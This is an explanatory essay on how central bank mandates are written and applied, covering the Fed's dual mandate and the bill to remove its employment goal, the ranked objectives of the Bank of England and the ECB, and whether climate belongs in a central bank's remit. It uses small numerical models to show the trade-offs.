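Interest rates affect employment whether or not the law mentions it. According to the Congressional Research Service, tight policy in the Fed's own model of the economy can hold employment below its maximum for several years. Supporters of a single goal argue that the effect fades and that in the long run the central bank controls only inflation, but people who spend those years out of work do not get them back when the economy returns to its trend. If legislators leave employment out of the mandate, the bank will still put people out of work when it fights inflation, but it will have no legal duty to consider the lost jobs.

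Most of the time, a second goal also requires no trade-off, because the same change in the interest rate promotes both stable prices and high employment.

Bundick and Petrosky-Nadeau (2026) argue in *A Dual Mandate Can Support Price Stability* that an employment goal can make inflation steadier. In their account, employment recovers slowly from a slump because firms and workers take time to find each other, so a bank with an employment goal keeps its rate low for longer than inflation alone would justify. Businesses that expect this also expect customers to return, so they have less reason to cut prices during the slump, and inflation falls less. The effect is most useful when the interest rate is near zero, because the expectation of low rates later partly replaces the cuts the bank can no longer make.

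After a fall in spending, a central bank with two goals can behave exactly like one that follows average inflation targeting, the policy the Fed adopted in 2020 and has since dropped. The two behave differently after a supply shock, such as a jump in oil prices, when the two goals conflict. Bundick and Petrosky-Nadeau tested the argument in a model set up to match the fluctuations of the American economy, so they have shown how an employment goal could help, but not that it has done so in practice.

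### How much weight to put on jobs

A small model shows what a bank with two goals has to decide after a supply shock. The inflation gap is inflation minus its target. The output gap is the percentage by which the economy produces more or less than it can sustain, and it stands in for employment here. The bank tries to keep this cost as low as possible:

cost = (inflation gap)² + λ × (output gap)²

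Here λ is the weight that the bank puts on output. A bank that cared only about inflation would have a λ of zero. The bank cannot choose the two gaps separately, because

inflation gap = κ × output gap + shock

where κ is the number of points by which inflation falls when the bank pushes output down by 1 percent, and the shock is a rise in inflation that the bank did not cause.

If the shock is zero, the bank can close both gaps whatever its λ. If it isn't, the bank should push output down until the next bit of lost output would hurt as much as the inflation it removes. That gives

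inflation gap = λ / (λ + κ²) × shock

output gap = −κ / (λ + κ²) × shock

Suppose κ is 0.5 and a jump in energy prices adds 4 points to inflation. The last column of the table uses Okun's law, a rule of thumb that unemployment rises by about half a point for each percent of lost output.

| λ | Inflation above target (points) | Output below its sustainable level (percent) | Extra unemployment, roughly (points) |
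|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.048 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.042 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

With a λ of 0.25, a percentage point of unemployment counts as much as a point of inflation, which is perhaps the most natural meaning of two equal goals. The American workforce is about 170 million people, so the difference between the second row and the last is more than four million jobs. A central bank could call either row a balanced approach, and Congress has never said which it prefers.

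The values 0.048 and 1.042 come from *Designing a Simple Loss Function for Central Banks* (Debortoli, Kim and colleagues, 2019). The smaller one is a standard figure that the economist Michael Woodford had derived from a simple model. Debortoli and colleagues used a richer model, which other economists had estimated on American data, to calculate how well off households would be under different values of λ. Households did best when the bank used a λ of 1.042, more than twenty times Woodford's figure. Debortoli and colleagues conclude that a dual mandate makes a lot of sense.

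They give two reasons. First, steadying output also steadies other things that matter to households, so the output gap in the formula stands in for more than output alone. Second, inflation does less harm in their model than in simpler ones. In this kind of model, inflation is wasteful because firms change their prices at different times and customers switch to whichever firm has not yet raised its price, so little is wasted if customers do not switch much. The result held when they allowed for errors in measuring the economy and for large shocks that put the goals in conflict.

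This is the best formal support for the dual mandate, but it depends on inflation being fairly harmless. Households that dislike inflation because it makes their pay hard to plan around may be worse off than the model implies. The small model above also leaves out expectations. If people get used to inflation 3 points above target and ask for matching pay rises, next year's shock will be bigger, which is a reason to choose a lower λ than the table alone suggests. The value of κ is only illustrative. Many estimates for the United States before the pandemic were much smaller, and with a κ of 0.1 even a bank with a λ of 0.048 would let inflation rise by 3.3 points, because pushing it down would reduce output so much.

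A bank's legal goals also don't determine the weight it uses. A bank with inflation as its only legal goal can still bring inflation down slowly to protect jobs, in effect using a high λ, and a bank with two legal goals can use a low one. Paul Volcker's Fed used a low λ in the early 1980s, when it raised rates and accepted very high unemployment to end inflation, even though Section 2A was already in force. Forty years later, under the same legal wording, the Fed kept its rate near zero while inflation tripled.

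### The bill to strike out employment

Republicans in Congress have tried several times to remove the employment goal. Most recently, on 16 September 2025, French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, introduced H.R. 5396, the *Price Stability Act of 2025*. Its one operative sentence would replace the words "maximum employment, stable prices," with "stable prices".

In *Chairman Hill Reintroduces Bill to Focus Federal Reserve Solely on Curbing Inflation*, the House Financial Services Committee described the bill as creating a single price stability mandate. But the bill as introduced would have kept moderate long-term interest rates in the law as a second goal, the one that presidents who want cheap borrowing find most useful.

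The committee held a hearing the next day. In a memo titled *Less Mandates. More Independence* (2025), its staff asked members to consider whether the Fed should have one goal, two, or more than two, and how extra goals affect its independence. Two of the four witnesses came from think tanks on the right, the American Action Forum and the Mises Institute, and a third was the chief economist of the US Chamber of Commerce. The fourth was Skanda Amarnath of Employ America, a group that campaigns for full employment. Part of the worry about extra goals concerned climate, although the Council on Foreign Relations thinks critics overstate it, since the Fed has mostly looked at how banks price climate risk in their loans.

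Hill mainly argued that the Fed had been "stretched between competing objectives". Marlin Stutzman, a co-sponsor, told the Washington Examiner that if the Fed looks after prices, supply and demand will fix the rest. He blamed the pandemic's "easy money" for inflation, and said the high interest rates that followed had made houses and cars unaffordable for young people.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute makes the fullest case for a single goal. It argues that officials with two goals must use their discretion about which to put first, which makes them harder for businesses to predict. They are tempted to pursue a visible gain in jobs now even if it brings inflation later, the problem Kydland and Prescott described. Politicians can pressure them more easily, because a president can point to the employment goal. A single goal would also give Congress a simple test of whether the Fed has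 done its job. The Congressional Research Service agrees that two goals, only one of which has a numerical target, make the Fed harder to judge.

The claim about political pressure is weaker than it looks. The institute's example is President Nixon, whose pressure on the Fed helped cause the inflation of the 1970s, but he left office three years before Congress wrote the dual mandate, so politicians can pressure a central bank without one. The argument about judging results is much stronger, because nobody outside the Fed can say by how much it has missed maximum employment.

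The Congressional Research Service argues against the bill that changing the mandate might make less difference than either side expects. A bank with a single goal still watches the labour market, since a shortage of workers often comes before inflation, while one with two goals has no reason to keep trying to raise employment for years if it accepts that doing so will only raise prices. There is no obvious difference in jobs between the United States and economies where price stability comes first. Inflation in the euro area has been close to the American rate. Japan and Switzerland have had less inflation, but both have also gone through years of falling prices.

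### What went wrong in 2021

The recent inflation is the test case for both sides. American inflation began to rise in April 2021, but the Fed did not raise its rate until March 2022, when inflation was around 7 percent and unemployment was 3.7 percent. If the employment goal caused that delay, the sponsors of H.R. 5396 have a strong argument.

The Congressional Research Service thinks the dual mandate was mostly not the reason the Fed was slow to raise rates in 2021. Unemployment was still 6.1 percent in April, so concern for jobs may have held the Fed back at first, but unemployment was below 5 percent by September. The bigger problem was a bad forecast. In June 2021 Fed officials expected inflation of between 1.6 and 2.5 percent in 2022, but it turned out to be more than 6 percent. They believed the rise was temporary, and a bank with one goal and the same forecast would have waited too.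 The European Central Bank, which ranks price stability first, didn't raise rates until July 2022.

The Fed's own announcements suggest that employment played a larger part than this. In September 2020 the FOMC promised to keep its rate near zero until inflation was on course to go moderately above 2 percent and employment had reached its maximum. By December 2021 inflation was about three times the target, and the FOMC declared the inflation condition met. It still held the rate near zero, with maximum employment the only condition left. In a speech in August 2026, Kevin Warsh, the Fed's current chair, said that promises about future rates might well have slowed the response in 2021.

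The forecast probably caused most of the delay, and the promise probably caused the last few months of it. Both the promise and the 2020 decision to respond only to shortfalls in employment came from the FOMC's own reading of section 2A. Congress could have prevented both by removing the employment goal, but the FOMC could also have avoided them under the existing law. Since 2025, it has moved back towards its earlier reading.

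The bill has got further than most observers of earlier attempts would have expected. On 13 May 2026 the committee approved an amended version by 30 votes to 21, according to LegiList's *Price Stability Act of 2025*, an online record of the bill. On 24 June the committee reported it to the full House under a new name, the *Price Stability Act of 2026*. It appears to have stopped there, and section 2A still has its three goals. Unless both chambers pass the bill, it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

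### Kevin Warsh and the "cruel choice"

Warsh took over from Jerome Powell on 22 May 2026 (Fortune, 2026), with a reputation for putting inflation first. In his prepared statement for his confirmation hearing, he wrote that Congress had given the Fed the mission of ensuring price stability "without excuse or equivocation" (Associated Press, 2026). Senator Raphael Warnock then asked him in writing which half of the dual mandate worried him more. Warsh chose neither in his reply, but promised to meet the Fed's responsibilities for financial stability, which he called consistent with the dual mandate (*Questions for The Honorable Kevin Warsh*, 2026).

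The Competitive Enterprise Institute had urged him to ask Congress for a single goal. As chair, he has instead described both goals as the Fed's legal duty. In July he told the House, in his *Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress* (2026), that regular testimony keeps the Fed faithful to its mandate of "full employment and price stability".

Warsh thinks the two goals do not really conflict. At his first press conference, he rejected the idea that a Fed chair has to choose between low inflation and high employment, saying, "I don't believe that we have a cruel choice" (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*, 2026). In his August speech, *In Our Time* (2026), he added that high inflation itself does great harm to prosperity, and he called 2 percent "a firm, fixed target". He has set up a task force to review how the Fed thinks about inflation, but its review does not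 cover the 2 percent target.

Warsh's view is well supported over several years, since few economists now believe that higher inflation can raise employment permanently. It is not well supported over one or two years if the inflation comes from a supply shock, and in June the FOMC attributed part of the inflation to supply shocks, including energy. In the model above, a central bank facing such a shock has to trade one goal off against the other, even if its chair prefers not to describe it that way.

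In 2026 the choice has been easy. When Warsh spoke in late August, the latest figures put inflation at 3.7 percent and unemployment at 4.1 percent, a level he considered consistent with full employment. A bank with almost any λ would then lean towards higher rates. The FOMC raised its rate by a quarter of a point in September, to between 3.75 and 4 percent, and Warsh said in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) that it was focused predominantly on prices. It held the rate there on 28 October, when Warsh called conditions on the employment side "quite positive", according to the Federal Reserve's transcript for that day. The choice will be harder if energy prices keep inflation high while people start losing their jobs.

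Outsiders would struggle to follow the argument inside the FOMC if that happened. In June about half of Warsh's colleagues thought the rate should be higher by the end of the year, and the rest thought it should stay where it was or fall. They may have disagreed about the forecast, or about how many jobs lower inflation is worth, and the public can't tell which from the "balanced approach".

Patrick Harker, a Wharton professor and former head of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in *The Fed Chair Picked a Side. The Committee Should Write It Down* (2026) that the Fed has already chosen price stability for the times when its goals conflict, and that it should put that priority in writing. Doing so would make the Fed easier to predict and to judge. It would also mean that twelve unelected officials had ranked two goals that Congress has left unranked since 1977.

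## Ranked goals: the Bank of England and the European Central Bank

In the 1990s, legislators in Britain and the European Union wrote into law the kind of priority that Harker wants the Fed to state for itself. Both laws put price stability first and require the central bank to support wider economic policy as far as price stability permits. People who favour a ranked mandate think it combines the advantages of the other two designs, because the public knows which goal takes priority in a conflict and the bank still has a legal duty towards jobs and growth.

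### From the 1997 letter to the 1998 Act

For three centuries, almost nothing in law defined the Bank of England's purpose. Its founders created it in 1694 to raise money for a war against France, with a vague aim of promoting "the publick Good". Parliament nationalised it in 1946, again without stating its purpose. In their history, *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), two members of the Bank's staff, explain that this suited both sides. Senior officials feared that written objectives would limit their freedom to serve the national interest, and politicians did not want to give unelected people control of interest rates. Margaret Thatcher repeatedly rejected her own chancellors' proposals for an independent bank with objectives in law.

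Within days of Labour's victory in the May 1997 general election, the new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank would set interest rates to meet an inflation target chosen by the government. His letter to the Bank contained wording for its objectives that Parliament largely copied into the Bank of England Act 1998, according to *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (2025), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground. Section 11, in the part of the Act headed *Role of the Bank* (1998), makes it the Bank's objective "to maintain price stability" and, "subject to that", to support the government's economic policy, "including its objectives for growth and employment".

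Brown said twenty years later that he had meant the objectives to be "exactly the same as the Fed". The Fed's goals are not ranked, though, and as Salib and Ghazaleh point out, the British wording is much closer to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, in which European governments created the euro and set the objectives of the future European Central Bank. Britain took its monetary mandate from this treaty even though it never joined the euro.

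### What the Chancellor adds each year

Under section 12 of the Act, the Treasury specifies what price stability consists of and what the government's economic policy is. The Chancellor does this at least once a year in the remit, a letter to the governor. An elected minister therefore defines both of the Bank's objectives in section 11, and the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets Bank Rate, has only instrument independence. Van 't Klooster found no other major central bank whose finance ministry defines its target in this way.

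Chancellors have changed the inflation target without amending the Act. When the MPC began work in 1997, its target was 2.5 percent a year on RPIX, an index of retail prices that excludes mortgage interest. Since 2004 the target has been 2 percent on the consumer price index. That index usually showed lower inflation than RPIX, so the lower target was not stricter.

They have also used the remit to guide the MPC when its goals conflict. According to the main passage, quoted in Harrison and Waldron's *The MPC's remit and trade-off management* (2026), shocks will sometimes push inflation off target, and trying to keep it on target could cause "undesirable volatility in output", so the MPC may let inflation deviate for a time. In 2013 the Treasury added a passage on "exceptional circumstances", in which a shock is particularly large or its effects last a long time. The MPC will then probably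 face a harder choice between returning inflation to target quickly and keeping output steady. The addition made clear that the concern for output also applies when inflation is off target for longer.

The remit in force in December 2026 dates from 28 October 2026. In it, the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the target of 2 percent on the consumer price index, as Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026) reported. The target applies at all times and is symmetric, so the MPC must treat inflation of 1 percent as just as much a miss as inflation of 3 percent. Healey kept the passage on temporary deviations and the rule that the governor must write an open letter when inflation is more than one percentage point off target. The Act requires the Treasury to specify the remit again in the year that begins in June 2027.

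### Strict and loose ranking

The words "subject to that" can mean a strict ranking or a loose one. Under a strict ranking, the bank may consider jobs only when doing so makes no difference to inflation, so after a jump in energy prices it brings inflation down as fast as it can. Under a loose ranking, the bank must still get inflation back to target, but it may consider jobs when it decides how long to take.

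Suppose that a shock has pushed inflation to 5 percent, that the target is 2 percent, and that

inflation this year = inflation last year − 0.5 × percent of output lost this year

The table compares three ways to respond. Its last column uses the cost formula from the discussion of the Fed, with λ, the weight on output, set to 1.

| | Inflation in years 1, 2 and 3 | Output lost in years 1, 2 and 3 | Cost over three years |
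|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2, 2, 2 | 6, 0, 0 | 36 |
| Gradual | 4, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 17 |
| Partial | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 0, 0 | 16 |

A strict ranking requires the fast path, while a loose one allows the gradual path, which loses just as much output in total but avoids a deep slump. Both rule out the partial path, in which the bank stops halfway and leaves inflation at 4 percent permanently.

The partial path produces a slightly smaller total loss than the gradual one over three years, but it adds a loss of 4 every year after that, while the gradual path adds none. A patient bank with two equal goals would therefore reject the partial path too. In this example, ranking price stability first mainly protects against impatience, the weakness that worried Barro and Gordon.

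Harrison and Waldron, who work at the Bank, read the remit as a loose ranking. They reason that if a Chancellor warns against undesirable volatility in output, then λ, the weight on stabilising output, must generally be above zero. (Economists call a rate-setter with a λ of zero an "inflation nutter".) They find the same view in parliamentary debates, Treasury documents and the statements of many MPC members.

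The difference hardly mattered in the MPC's first ten years. Between 1993 and the end of 2007, British inflation was low, and shocks that forced a choice between stabilising prices and supporting output were fairly rare. Such shocks have been much more common since the financial crisis, so the MPC has repeatedly had to decide how far to let inflation stray from its target.

The remit does not settle that question. Harrison and Waldron compare it to an incomplete contract, in which the government sets only broad terms and leaves the MPC to choose λ. They think the right value depends on the kind of inflation. When a rise in world energy prices directly raises petrol and heating bills, λ should be high, because a rate rise would take effect only after the jump had dropped out of the annual inflation rate. It should be moderate when firms pass on higher energy costs along the supply chain, and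 low when wages and prices start to push each other up.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, took the same view in a May 2026 speech, *Remaining anchored*. He said that the remit leaves the choice of λ to the MPC, depending on the situation, and that when inflation is far off target the Chancellor can say publicly whether the balance is right. A loosely ranked mandate thus leaves the weighting of goals about as open as the Fed's "balanced approach" does, although in Britain an elected minister can publicly challenge the central bank's choice.

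### When practice departs from the law

The legal ranking of a central bank's goals is a poor guide to how it behaves. The Fed's two goals are unranked, but many people read them as putting prices first, and the FOMC's definition of maximum employment supports that reading. *Mandates are Never Narrow* (van 't Klooster and Monnet, 2024) cites Paul Volcker's campaign against inflation as an example of a central bank ignoring a new mandate.

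By contrast, some critics say the Bank of England does too little to control inflation. The economist Paul Ormerod complains in *It's not the Bank of England's job to support the Chancellor* that its Monetary Policy Committee behaves as if its job were to protect the economy and help the government. His evidence is that inflation had been below 2 percent in only one month of the previous five years, September 2024. Eida, in *Time to restore true independence to the Bank of England*, blames the Bank's competing objectives.

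Years of inflation above target do not show that the MPC put jobs first, because a bank that cares only about inflation will also miss its target if it forecasts badly. Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chair who reviewed the MPC's forecasts, found them about as accurate as those of other central banks and of private forecasters in Britain, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). Harrison and Waldron's data also count against Ormerod's view. If the MPC had simply been protecting the economy, output would have been at or above its sustainable level while inflation was high. In many quarters since 2008, inflation was above target and output was below its sustainable level, as one would expect from a bank accepting a partial miss on both goals. Estimates of sustainable output are very uncertain, however, and statisticians often revise them heavily.

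A longer comparison is more favorable to the British system, but it is weak evidence that ranking the goals helped. Consumer price inflation has averaged 2.5 percent since independence, against 7.3 percent between 1967 and 1997, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026). The earlier period includes the 1970s, when inflation was high, and the government had already adopted an inflation target in 1992.

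Politicians on both sides have wanted to change the ranking. In 2020 Brown called for a dual mandate that would make the Bank "take unemployment as seriously as inflation". In 2022, during a Conservative leadership contest, some suggested making the mandate tougher on inflation. Salib and Ghazaleh think the objectives have lasted because they are flexible. That may be so, but the flexibility also lets each side see the other's preference in what the MPC does.

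### The European Central Bank's second sentence

Article 127(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the ECB and the national central banks the primary objective of maintaining price stability. "Without prejudice to the objective of price stability", they "shall support the general economic policies in the Union" to help achieve the EU's objectives. These are set out in another treaty and include balanced growth, full employment, environmental protection, peace, and respect for cultural and linguistic diversity.

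Nobody disputes that price stability comes first, but people disagree about what the second objective requires of the ECB once prices are stable. Some read the sentence as a tie-breaker. When two measures would serve price stability equally well, the ECB should pick the one that does more for the EU's other aims. Others read it as a duty to support those aims wherever the ECB can do so without harming price stability, even when it has no price-stability reason to act.

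A simple example separates the two. Let *r* be the ECB's main interest rate. Let *d* be a discount, in percentage points, on money that the ECB lends to commercial banks if they pass it on to small firms. Suppose that

inflation = 5 − *r* + 0.2 × *d*

unemployment = 4 + *r* − *d*

Without the discount, the ECB sets *r* at 3, which gives inflation of 2 percent and unemployment of 7 percent. With a discount of one point, it has to raise *r* to 3.2 to keep inflation at 2 percent, and unemployment falls to 6.2 percent. The scheme doesn't harm price stability and brings the EU closer to full employment, so under the duty to act the ECB should introduce it, or at least explain why not. Under the tie-breaker the ECB doesn't have to introduce it, because the main rate already achieves price stability and the ECB doesn't need to choose between measures.

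If the ECB needs a lending scheme anyway, for instance because it cannot usefully cut its main rate further, then under both readings it should choose the design that helps small firms, provided that design works equally well on inflation. Whether the readings differ therefore depends on which measures the ECB has to compare. If it had to consider every tool it could lawfully use, the discount with *r* at 3.2 would tie with the plain rate of 3, and even the tie-breaker would favour the discount.

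The treaty's wording favours the duty to act, because it uses "shall support" and because exact ties are so rare that the sentence would have little effect as a tie-breaker. The best argument for the tie-breaker is that cheap credit for small firms means a slightly higher rate for everyone else, and choices of that kind usually belong to parliaments. Such measures are also riskier than the example suggests. Nobody knows the 0.2 in advance, so a cautious central bank can nearly always argue that a scheme might endanger price stability.

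Many European central banks did run such schemes until the late 1990s, though, charging a lower rate for refinancing export credit, according to van 't Klooster and Monnet. The ECB, by contrast, paid little attention to its second objective, and they found only 11 speeches mentioning it between 1998 and 2019.

### Who decides what the second goal contains

Van 't Klooster and Monnet also raise the most serious objection to ranked mandates. The EU's list of objectives is so general that the ECB can pick the ones it likes, or none of them. For example, the ECB went from ignoring its second objective to giving itself, in effect, a climate mandate in its 2021 strategy review, although the treaty text had not changed and it had little discussion with the EU's other institutions. Van 't Klooster and Monnet welcome greener policy but object to how the ECB reached the decision.

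Changing the list of goals would not solve the problem. In 2024 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for the ECB to have at least a growth goal, but growth is already among the objectives that the ECB has to support. Amending the treaty is also very hard, because every member state has to ratify the change.

The usual reply to the objection is that elected politicians can fill in the list themselves. Van 't Klooster and Monnet want the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet, to specify and rank the ECB's secondary objectives. To protect the ECB's independence, these would be proposals that it could decline, since the treaty forbids it to take instructions from governments. Van 't Klooster and Monnet cite the British remit letter as a similar dialogue that already works, and Salib and Ghazaleh say the letter gives the Bank of England's objectives continuing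 democratic legitimacy.

The remit sets a number for the Bank's first objective, price stability, but gives much less guidance on the second, supporting the government's economic policy. In March 2026 a Treasury minister, Lord Livermore, was asked about widening the remit to include growth and replied that the government had no plans to change it (Parallel Parliament, *Bank of England*, 2026). He described the policy that the MPC has to support as being to "restore broad based and resilient growth built on strong and secure foundations", which would change few members' votes. As Chancellor, Reeves (2024) had gone further in *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee*, describing price stability as a prerequisite for the government's objective. If low inflation is the first step towards growth, the second goal gives the MPC hardly any reason to depart from the first. The 2024 remit also covered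 energy security and net zero, but gave no guidance on how the MPC should weigh them.

On the day he issued the current MPC remit, Healey also wrote to the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks after the stability of the financial system, and made a more specific request than he had made of the MPC. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), he asked it to improve access to home ownership without prejudicing financial stability, and to consider how its limits on large mortgages could help. He could probably be more specific because this committee has a tool that fits the request. The MPC mostly works through one interest rate, and by Tinbergen's rule it could not meet both its inflation target and a precise second target.

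The British example therefore answers only part of the objection. A minister who writes the list takes responsibility for it, which is better than officials choosing for themselves. But the list can change with every Chancellor, and Salib and Ghazaleh note that some people want Parliament to have more say over it. The list also does not specify how much inflation the MPC should accept for the sake of jobs, which is where the MPC has most of its discretion.

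MPs on the Treasury Committee opened an inquiry on 24 September 2026 into whether the remit still suits the British economy. In written evidence published on 2 December, the Bank asked them to preserve the remit's essential principles and described price stability as primary, according to Financial News. It also said that a yearly remit is unusual. In many other countries the central bank sets the target itself or agrees it with the government, and the two review it perhaps every five years.

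## Whether climate belongs in a central bank's remit

In March 2021 Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, told the Bank of England that the government's economic policy included moving to net zero, meaning an economy that on balance adds no greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. Four months later the ECB published a climate plan. The Federal Reserve had joined the central banks' climate network but refused to go much further, and it has since left. The ECB and the Fed reached opposite conclusions about climate, though neither bank's legal mandate had changed.

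### How buying bonds takes sides

When its interest rate is already near zero, a central bank can create money to buy bonds, a policy called quantitative easing. The purchases push up bond prices, so governments and companies can borrow more cheaply. Central banks mostly buy government bonds, but the Bank of England and the ECB also bought company bonds. To avoid favouring particular firms, they aimed for market neutrality, which in practice meant buying roughly in proportion to what was on the market.

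Van 't Klooster argues that no purchase is neutral. When the central bank buys a type of bond, that type becomes scarcer. When it accepts a bond as collateral, or security, for its loans to commercial banks, it gives them a reason to hold that bond. A central bank that follows the market also reproduces the market's bias towards carbon-intensive industries. One likely reason for this bias is that power companies and steelmakers own a lot of expensive plant and pay for it by issuing bonds, while many cleaner businesses are small or borrow from banks.

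Suppose heavy emitters produce 30 percent of an economy's output but have issued €60 billion of its €100 billion of company bonds. The central bank wants to buy €10 billion of these bonds, and each 1 percent of a group's bonds that it buys lowers that group's borrowing costs by 0.03 percentage points. It can buy in proportion to the market, or tilt its purchases by moving €2 billion from heavy emitters to everyone else. The table shows each group's yearly savings once it has renewed all its bonds.

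| | Heavy emitters | Other issuers |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds on the market | €60 billion | €40 billion |
| **In proportion:** bank buys | €6 billion | €4 billion |
| Fall in borrowing cost (points) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Saving per year | €180 million | €120 million |
| **Tilted:** bank buys | €4 billion | €6 billion |
| Fall in borrowing cost (points) | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Saving per year | €120 million | €180 million |

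Buying corporate bonds in proportion to the amount each company has issued looks neutral among companies that issue bonds, because everyone's borrowing cost falls by the same amount. It does not look neutral compared with the whole economy, because heavy emitters get 60 percent of the saving but produce 30 percent of the output. The bank has to use one of these comparisons, and a mandate for "price stability" does not specify which.

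Tilting reverses the split but leaves the total saving at €300 million, so the boost to spending is about the same. Heavy emitters still borrow more cheaply than they would if the bank had bought nothing, and tilting gives them only a weak reason to change. A steelmaker with €1 billion of bonds would save €2.5 million a year if it became clean enough to count in the other group. If that meant emitting a million tonnes less carbon dioxide a year, it would save more than €50 million a year on permits in the EU's emissions trading system, at 2022 to 2025 prices.

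Van 't Klooster and Monnet conclude from cases like this that a narrow mandate is an illusion. The law lets central bankers act on many considerations, and ignoring some of them doesn't narrow the mandate. They write that market neutrality has "at best, a shallow basis" in the ECB's legal mandate, yet the ECB long used it to dismiss complaints that it was supporting fossil fuel companies. They also recall that supervisors let global banks build up risk before 2008, and think ignoring climate change today would be a bigger mistake.

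The argument shows that officials make choices with winners and losers, but it is less successful in showing that they should choose with the climate in mind. A side effect is different from an aim. A bank that buys bonds in proportion to the market follows a rule that outsiders can check, while a bank that tilts its purchases away from heavy emitters has to decide who counts as one. A bank can also avoid most of the problem by buying only government bonds. The Fed is already close to this, since Congress lets it lend to ordinary companies only in "unusual and exigent circumstances".

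Central bankers have to choose either way, so van 't Klooster and Monnet want the European Parliament to ask the ECB for an impact assessment comparing each new programme with the alternatives. They also propose a European Credit Council, an advisory body that would collect opinions from civil society and give members of Parliament expertise to match the ECB's.

### Climate as a risk to prices and banks

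A second argument for inclusion is that climate falls within even a narrow mandate. Van 't Klooster and Monnet argue that volatile energy prices are still the main source of short-term shocks to inflation, and that no central bank will be able to hold inflation at a steady 2 percent if the world warms by three degrees. They add that raising interest rates to fight inflation can make matters worse, because high rates hurt clean energy more than fossil fuels.

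Higher interest rates raise the cost of wind power more than that of gas power, because most of a wind farm's cost comes upfront, while a gas plant is cheaper to build but needs fuel every year. Suppose that a wind farm costs €100 million and a gas plant with the same output costs €20 million plus €4.6 million of fuel a year, and that both last 25 years. If the owners borrow at 3 percent, each plant costs about €5.7 million a year, including repayment of the loan. At 6 percent, the wind farm costs €7.8 million a year and the gas plant €6.2 million. A rate rise meant to bring down inflation, which gas prices may have caused, therefore leaves the country more dependent on gas. Van 't Klooster and Monnet propose a lower central bank rate for refinancing green projects, like the old discounts for export credit.

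This is a real drawback of high rates, but it is hard to turn into a rule for setting them. A central bank tries to bring inflation back to target within two or three years, but new wind farms take years to build, and one country's emissions have only a slight effect on the global climate. A bank that kept rates low to reduce energy prices in the 2040s might well miss its inflation target throughout the 2020s.

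The case is stronger for bank supervision. If a commercial bank has lent heavily against houses that will flood, or to coal mines that will close, its supervisor should want to know, whatever its views on climate policy. Even critics of green monetary policy accept this. Peter Conti-Brown, an American scholar of the Fed, goes further and thinks a central bank needs no special permission from legislators to deal with climate risks to banks, because its statutes are broad.

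### What the laws say

The remaining argument for including climate is that the law already requires it. The EU aims in the ECB's secondary objective include environmental protection, and climate becomes part of the Bank of England's secondary objective whenever the Chancellor puts it in the remit. Section 2A of the Federal Reserve Act contains nothing similar.

Simon Dikau and Ulrich Volz examined the mandates of 135 central banks in *Central Bank Mandates, Sustainability Objectives and the Promotion of Green Finance* (2021). They found that 12 percent had an explicit sustainability objective and another 40 percent had a duty to support their government's policies, which in most cases included sustainability goals. Nearly half had neither, so the case for those banks to act on climate has to rest on the risks to prices and banks.

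Even the 12 percent may overstate how many legislators had the environment in mind, because "sustainable" growth can simply mean growth that lasts. British remits already included the phrase "strong, sustainable and balanced growth", so when the government wanted to include the climate in 2021, Sunak had to add that this growth should also be environmentally sustainable.

### The charge of mission creep

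Critics call it mission creep when a public body takes on aims that its law did not clearly give it. Rosa Lastra, a professor of banking law at Queen Mary University of London, makes this criticism in *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis* (2025). The case for independence was about monetary policy and stable prices. Lastra argues that people trust a central bank less to control inflation when it oversteps its mandate or seems to, and that they eventually question why it should be independent at all.

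Perceptions seem to matter as much as conduct. The Fed did far less about climate than the ECB, but worries about climate were still part of the Republican campaign to cut the Fed's mandate to one goal. Otmar Issing, a former ECB chief economist, told a House of Lords committee in 2021 that central banks had moved closer to political decisions during the financial crisis and the pandemic, and Lastra expects a wider mandate to bring them closer still. But high inflation has damaged trust in central banks since 2021, so it would be hard to show that climate work did much of the harm.

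Lastra's second objection concerns democratic authority. A green bond programme moves money towards some companies and away from others, which parliaments normally do through taxes and spending. Leonidas Zelmanovitz, in a letter that Lastra quotes, asks why supporters of such programmes do not put their choices to the people's representatives and ask for the funds. Supporters will struggle to answer if their reason is that the representatives would refuse.

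Conti-Brown put the best counter-argument to Lastra in private correspondence. A central bank that drifts into climate policy by itself has a legitimacy problem, but elected governments have often told central banks to respond. Conti-Brown suggested that someone who objects even then is defending a particular idea of what central banks ought to do, rather than democracy. Lastra's answer is that inflation and instability are so costly that constitutions may be justified in limiting central banks, much as the German constitution forbids the abolition of democracy by democratic means. That position is coherent, though it requires voters to accept a limit on their own power. Mission creep is therefore a stronger charge against the ECB, which largely interpreted its treaty itself, than against the Bank of England, which had a letter from the Chancellor.

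The third objection is that central banks lack a suitable instrument. By Tinbergen's rule, a central bank cannot use one interest rate to steer both inflation and emissions. Tilting bond purchases gives it a second instrument, but the effect was weak in the example above, and the bank can tilt purchases only while it is buying company bonds. It buys them when inflation is too low, regardless of what climate policy requires at the time. Governments have better instruments, including carbon prices, subsidies and planning law.

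Lastra and Christina Skinner have argued that whether central banks should address climate depends on the function involved. They warn against using monetary policy for environmental goals but see benefits in measuring climate risk when supervising banks. Lastra (2024), in *Mission creep, democratic accountability and central bank independence*, adds that legislators should match any new power with more scrutiny, such as thematic parliamentary reviews and independent evaluations.

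### Five years of British remits

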